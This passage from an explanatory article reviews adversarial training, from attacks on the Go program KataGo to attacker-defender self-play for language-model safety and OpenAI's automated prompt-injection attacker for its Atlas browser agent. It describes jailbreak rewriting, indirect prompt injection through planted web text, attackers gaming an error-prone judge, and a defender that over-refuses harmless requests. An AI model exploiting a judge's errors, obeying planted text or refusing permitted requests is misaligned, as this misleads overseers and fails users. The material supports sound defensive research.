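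In round 9, the adversary recovered even though it began as a copy of the weak eighth adversary. It first settled on a very consistent shape for the stones inside the ring, then abandoned it for what *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the study's website, describes as a diamond of four stones. During the first phase, it could have passed a test of whether its behaviour had stopped changing, even though it had not yet found its final attack. More training may not be the only reason it improved, because early in the round the researchers also changed the game settings used in training to match those used in testing.

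A stuck adversary also weakens the next defence block. The protagonists in rounds 6, 7 and 9 trained against adversaries 5, 6 and 8, and Tseng and colleagues doubt whether the protagonists learned much from such weak opponents. Three of the nine adversaries that the final protagonist had trained against were therefore weak.

### The cost of attack and defence

Over the nine rounds, attack training took 5,114 GPU-days and defence training took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The study also reports that the ninth adversary used only 26 per cent as much compute as the final protagonist. Both figures are correct, because the second compares two individual agents rather than total attack and defence training over the nine rounds.

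The ratio of 18 to 1 covers only the training within the nine rounds, while the 26 per cent figure compares all the training behind each side. The adversary's total is 7,337 GPU-days, including its original training by Wang and colleagues. The protagonist's total is 28,296 GPU-days, of which 21,681 were KataGo's ordinary training. Most of the rest were used to train the adversaries it trained against.

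On average, a defence block took about 31 GPU-days and an attack block about 568. The protagonist quickly learned to beat any attack it was shown, but finding the next attack was slow and took much more compute. A developer with limited compute will be tempted to shorten the adversary's blocks, as Tseng and colleagues did from round 6. Shorter blocks make a weak adversary more likely, which can make the next defence block look successful.

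The ratio of 18 to 1 isn't a target for other systems, because the protagonist began as a superhuman player and needed only small corrections. An untrained walking robot would need far more training of its own. Even at this ratio, three of the nine adversaries did poorly.

Tseng and colleagues recommend finding more efficient ways to train a wider variety of adversaries. All nine of their adversaries used the cyclic attack, perhaps partly because each started from the one before. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, but the protagonists had to learn to beat each version separately.

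A different starting point can produce a different attack. Against KataGo's December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary from the early checkpoint that predates the cyclic attack. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits without using a ring.

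### What one game can show

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than in most domains. The game is exactly zero-sum, the adversary has few options at each turn, and the protagonist is far stronger than any human. Their results show convincingly that a much stronger attack within the same rules can remain available even when the protagonist has a flat training curve and beats every earlier adversary, and two new attacks on it have levelled off.

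The study can't show how often this happens, because it describes one nine-round run with one attack algorithm, and the researchers changed several settings during it. The proportion of adversaries that got stuck, a third, may not hold for other tasks, such as training a walking robot. Go may also be unusually prone to hidden attacks, since it has an enormous number of positions and the loss of one large group can decide the game. On boards smaller than 11 by 11, none of the adversaries won with its characteristic attack. But only about 6 per cent of their training games were on boards that small, so this may reflect a lack of practice.

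Researchers have also tried changing the protagonist's network. KataGo's developer suspected that the weakness came from the program's convolutional design, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary fine-tuned against this program won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

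Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs in a network that reduced one adversary program's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. This is an improvement, but KataGo's first defence reduced the original adversary's success rate by more, and further training then restored much of the attack's strength.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions continuing work on blind spots through 2025, and in August 2026 the project began moving its self-play training to transformer networks. The strength ratings on KataGo's training page come only from games between KataGo networks, and such games had failed to expose the cyclic weakness for years. The page reports no test of the new networks against an adversary trained to beat them.

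## Language-model attackers and defenders trained together

When both players are language models, papers call the adversary the attacker and the protagonist the defender. Developers usually have a third model, called the judge, decide whether a reply was harmful, because no rule can settle that the way the rules of Go settle who has won.

Each round starts from a seed, a short request that may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed, the defender replies, and the judge labels the reply. Both players' rewards depend on that label. Developers include harmless seeds because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The judge also checks that the rewritten prompt keeps the seed's intent, so the attacker can't win by changing the subject. This check is part of the attack budget.

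The defender may also be an agent that reads web pages or email while carrying out a task. The attacker then plants text in what the agent will read, a method known as indirect prompt injection, and the judge evaluates the agent's actions.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes an older approach that trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published methods for training both together.

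### Attack success rate

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, define the attack success rate as the proportion of prompts that elicit harmful behaviour. It plays the same role as the win rate in Go, so the adversary gap is again in percentage points.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a defender on 158 harmful requests, with ten attack plans for each. The attacks succeeded in 43.0 per cent of the 1,580 attempts, but at least one plan worked on 85.4 per cent of the requests. Even if each attempt had only an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on about 40 per cent of requests.

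The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded 86.4 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the same model and benchmark, Wen and colleagues report 70.1 per cent and Paulus and colleagues 69.6 per cent. The three papers used different judges, which probably explains much of the difference.

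The attack success rate can also be low because the defender refuses too much. One defender trained by Paulus and colleagues gave harmful replies to 1.5 per cent of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, but it complied with only 45.6 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 98.8 per cent before training. All three papers therefore report compliance with harmless prompts as well.

### Three training schemes

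The three papers call their methods Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues), MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) and AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues):

| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One model in both roles | Two models | Two models |
| Updates | Both roles at every step | Blocks of 15 steps, with the other player frozen | Both players at every step |
| Main reward | Zero-sum | Zero-sum | Not zero-sum |
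| Judge | A safety classifier | A safety classifier | A general model that compares two outputs |
| Weight of the penalty for leaving the starting model | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| End of training | Step 200 of a planned 300 | Step 200 of a planned 300 | 48 hours or 1,000 steps |

These end points limit the amount of training, but they don't test whether the attacker has finished learning.

Wen and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender because the two sets of rewards pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues had to normalise the rewards separately for each role.

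In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one. The game isn't zero-sum because an attacker rewarded for every bad reply could win by making the defender produce gibberish. The definitions of the gaps therefore fit only approximately, as with the lunar lander.

A language model can also fail as an attacker in an unusual way, by refusing the task. Wen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, another open model, often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained their attackers on examples. Paulus and colleagues used a copy of Llama with its safety training removed. Without such measures, the attack success rate could stay flat and low simply because the attacker is refusing to attack.

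Even a willing attacker may stop learning when the defender gets too far ahead. MAGIC uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several attacks from the same seed and scores each one by

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If every attack in the group earns the same reward, none has an advantage and the attacker learns nothing from the group. MAGIC uses groups of four, so with a success rate of 9 per cent and independent attempts, all four attacks fail in about 69 per cent of groups. Small differences in the other reward terms may remain, but they are little help in judging which attack came closest to working.

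*Learning to Attack and Defend* also uses GRPO, and it trains the attacker on a curriculum beforehand so that the defender doesn't dominate. AdvGame's judge compares two attacks and picks the better one, even when both have failed. This still provides some training signal, although the choice may be nearly random if the two failures look alike.

### What the curves and tests show

Liu and colleagues prove that if Self-RedTeam's zero-sum game reaches equilibrium, the defender gives every prompt a reply that is safe according to the judge. If some prompt led to an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so the pair could not have been in equilibrium. Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training converges to an equilibrium.

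Wen and colleagues prove the stronger result that, at equilibrium, every reply the defender might give is safe, not only the average one. This equilibrium requires the defender to give its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never writes. Training provides little evidence of how the defender would reply to those prompts, because it doesn't practise on them.

In principle, these games should cycle less than matching pennies, because the defender reads the attack before it replies. A defender with a separate table entry for each prompt could learn the best reply to each one and keep it. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so it is not guaranteed to do this.

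In Self-RedTeam's training curves, averaged over three runs, the defender starts badly and improves steadily while the attacker's success falls. The share of harmless replies levels off near 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training has moved towards the safe equilibrium. But the learning rate had fallen to about a third of its starting value by step 200, which would flatten the curve even without convergence.

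In the Self-RedTeam comparison run, a defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks reached nearly perfect harmlessness faster than the Self-RedTeam defender but did worse on most benchmarks of unfamiliar attacks, which is another reason for caution.

Paulus and colleagues later tested a Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B with their own AdvGame attacker, which succeeded on 40.9 per cent of requests when given ten attempts at each. A success rate of about 5 per cent per attempt could produce this result, so it is consistent with a training curve near 100 per cent. It also shows how often an attacker can succeed through repeated attempts despite such a curve.

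MAGIC's evidence for convergence is a cross-play matrix, which pits attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early, the defenders adapted quickly, and later attackers had increasing difficulty finding better attacks. Wen and colleagues conclude that the game gradually reached an equilibrium, but an attacker whose training had stalled would produce the same pattern.

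Their other tests make that a serious possibility. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, the trained attacker succeeded on 58.0 per cent of 600 requests, compared with 37.3 per cent for an untrained attacker. Against the MAGIC defender, the trained attacker succeeded on 9.0 per cent and the untrained one on 10.5 per cent. The 1.5-point difference could be due to chance, but the attacker had clearly lost its advantage against the defender it trained with.

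Stronger attacks on that defender existed. GPT-4o, a general model acting as judge, found harmful replies to 13.4 per cent of the 320 requests when they were unmodified, and to 54.7 per cent when an established automated attack could make repeated attempts. The MAGIC attacker wrote only one version of each request, but allowing repeated attempts is the relevant test for a defender that real users can question repeatedly.

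AdvGame's tests show why the definition of the budget matters. Its attacker succeeded against its Qwen defender on 11.3 per cent of 320 requests. Two held-out methods that write readable prompts, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on 7.2 and 10.0 per cent. A third held-out method, GCG, succeeded on 25.3 per cent, but it produces unreadable text, which Paulus and colleagues exclude from their defence because other filters can catch it. If the budget allows any text, the adversary gap is at least 14 percentage points. If it allows only readable text, these tests put no useful lower limit on the gap, because neither PAIR nor TAP did better than the current attacker.

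Held-out attackers that adapt to the defender still succeeded some of the time in all three studies. For each request, these attackers search for a prompt that works, which is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But the studies' main tests don't include the retraining test described earlier.

The papers' results also differ on whether training the attacker lowers the attack success rate against the final defender. When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker fixed, the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent. In the same comparison in MAGIC, the rate fell from 19.8 to 12.7 per cent, although the defender also complied with fewer harmless prompts.

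Another of AdvGame's design choices, keeping a running average of each model's recent versions, had a larger effect. Paulus and colleagues generate training text from these averages and keep them as the final models. Without averaging, the WildJailbreak rate was 49.5 per cent. Averaging can steady two learners, as the theory section showed, but the theorems about average iterates don't cover AdvGame because it averages network parameters instead of policies.

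### Attackers that repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for repeating whatever works, so the attacker's outputs can collapse onto a few attacks. After that, its behaviour and success rate may hardly change.

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its success rate stayed high, but it wrote variations on the same few themes even when the seeds were about different subjects. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, and one tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of them. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender kept learning, no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives rare ones little weight, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender.

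They also tracked two diversity scores during training:

- Self-BLEU measures how many short runs of words the attacks share, so a higher score means more repetition.
- Embedding similarity converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the lists are. It can detect the same idea in different words.

By both scores, the attacker's diversity fell steadily against the fixed defender and remained higher in Self-RedTeam. Falling diversity alongside a flat success rate is a useful warning of collapse. Diversity that stays high is less informative, because an attacker can write many different prompts that all fail. Wen and colleagues object to measuring strength by diversity for this reason, and measure success against saved defenders instead.

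An attacker trained against a fixed defender tends to collapse onto one attack because that attack keeps working. Training the defender as well removes the reward for that attack, but the defender may later forget how to resist it. *CoER* (2026) addresses both problems. Its attacker starts with varied successful examples, both sides train against current and past opponents, and saved attackers then help find the defender's remaining weaknesses.

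### A penalty that holds the attacker back

Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its starting version, which helps to keep its text readable. In AdvGame, each player maximises

expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where β is the weight of the penalty and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier to compare adversaries. The best attacker under this objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

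(starting probability) × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the starting model writes a stronger kind of attack once for every ten billion ordinary ones, and the stronger kind earns 1 more unit of reward. With β = 0.1, the penalised optimum uses the stronger kind only about twice in a million prompts, so the attacker could converge perfectly and still almost never write it. With β = 0.01, the optimum uses it almost every time. The β = 0.1 case is a practical example of the regularised gap described at the start.

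The values of the penalty coefficient β in the three papers aren't directly comparable because their rewards use different scales. MAGIC has no such penalty, so its attacker must have levelled off for another reason.

A developer can check this by measuring how far the attacker has moved from its starting model. Liu and colleagues calculated the starting model's perplexity on the attacks, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. It was 8.6 for the attacker trained against a fixed defender and 24.7 for Self-RedTeam's attacker, so the penalty had not kept the latter close to its starting point. High perplexity doesn't show that the attacks are effective, so a developer still needs to test the defender against attackers trained with a smaller penalty or none.

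### Errors by the judge

Both players learn to satisfy the judge, including where it is wrong. Let s be the true success rate, m the share of harmful replies that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly labels harmful. Then

measured success rate = (1 − m)s + f(1 − s).

With s = 2 per cent, m = 10 per cent and f = 5 per cent, the measured rate is 6.7 per cent, and almost three-quarters of the apparent successes are errors. As the defender improves, the measured rate levels off near 5 per cent instead of zero. The attacker may then learn to write prompts that draw harmless replies which the judge misclassifies as successful attacks. Its reward curve would look normal, but the defender would learn nothing about real attacks.

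When Paulus and colleagues replaced the judge that compares two outputs with one that scores each output separately, both players' validation rewards appeared to improve, but the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts rose from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent. The two reward curves came from different judges, so they weren't comparable. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores are easier to exploit, but they don't claim that this always holds.

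A second judge that takes no part in training can reveal this kind of problem, but only if it examines the trained models. Wen and colleagues compared two judges on the same replies from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The success rate was 24.1 per cent with Qwen3Guard, the safety classifier used to train MAGIC, and 25.6 per cent with GPT-4o. For the trained MAGIC defender, however, they report rates on the same 320 unmodified requests of 1.9 per cent with Qwen3Guard and 13.4 per cent with GPT-4o.

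Part of this difference may come from the test settings. The defender may also have learned to give replies that Qwen3Guard wrongly accepts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam's defender, which was trained with a different classifier, shows a similar gap (4.7 and 19.4 per cent). Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GPT-4o's finer scale. People would need to read a sample of the disputed replies to find out which judge is right.

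When Liu and colleagues trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with the original classifier, 8 of 11 safety measures improved, whereas overfitting to one judge would have made them worse. The defender also improved in their tests with held-out attack methods, which used still other judges. These results are good evidence that the defender's gains are partly real. But they don't show how many of the attacker's successes during training were real, which is what matters for judging whether the attacker had converged.

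### OpenAI's browser agent

Published accounts of deployed systems give much less detail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the Atlas browser's agent. The attacker can test an attack in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before submitting it. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

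When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains updated agents against its best automated attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. It also uses the findings to improve safeguards outside the model. By December 2025, OpenAI had released at least one agent trained this way to all Atlas users. According to OpenAI, the attacker had found strategies that did not appear in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

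OpenAI gives no rule for when to stop training the attacker, and it reports no success rates or training curves. It describes a continuing loop and expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, so it may see no reason to consider the attacker's training finished. But if the attacker stops finding new attacks, the loop gives no way to tell whether the agent has become robust or the attacker is stuck.

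*CoDeL* (2026), a research method for defending agents against planted text, makes the decision to stop training explicit. Its training loop checks a stopping condition after each round and has a maximum number of rounds.

Comparing attack success rates before and after an update would show whether OpenAI's loop is working. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* reports that a company spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful attacks.
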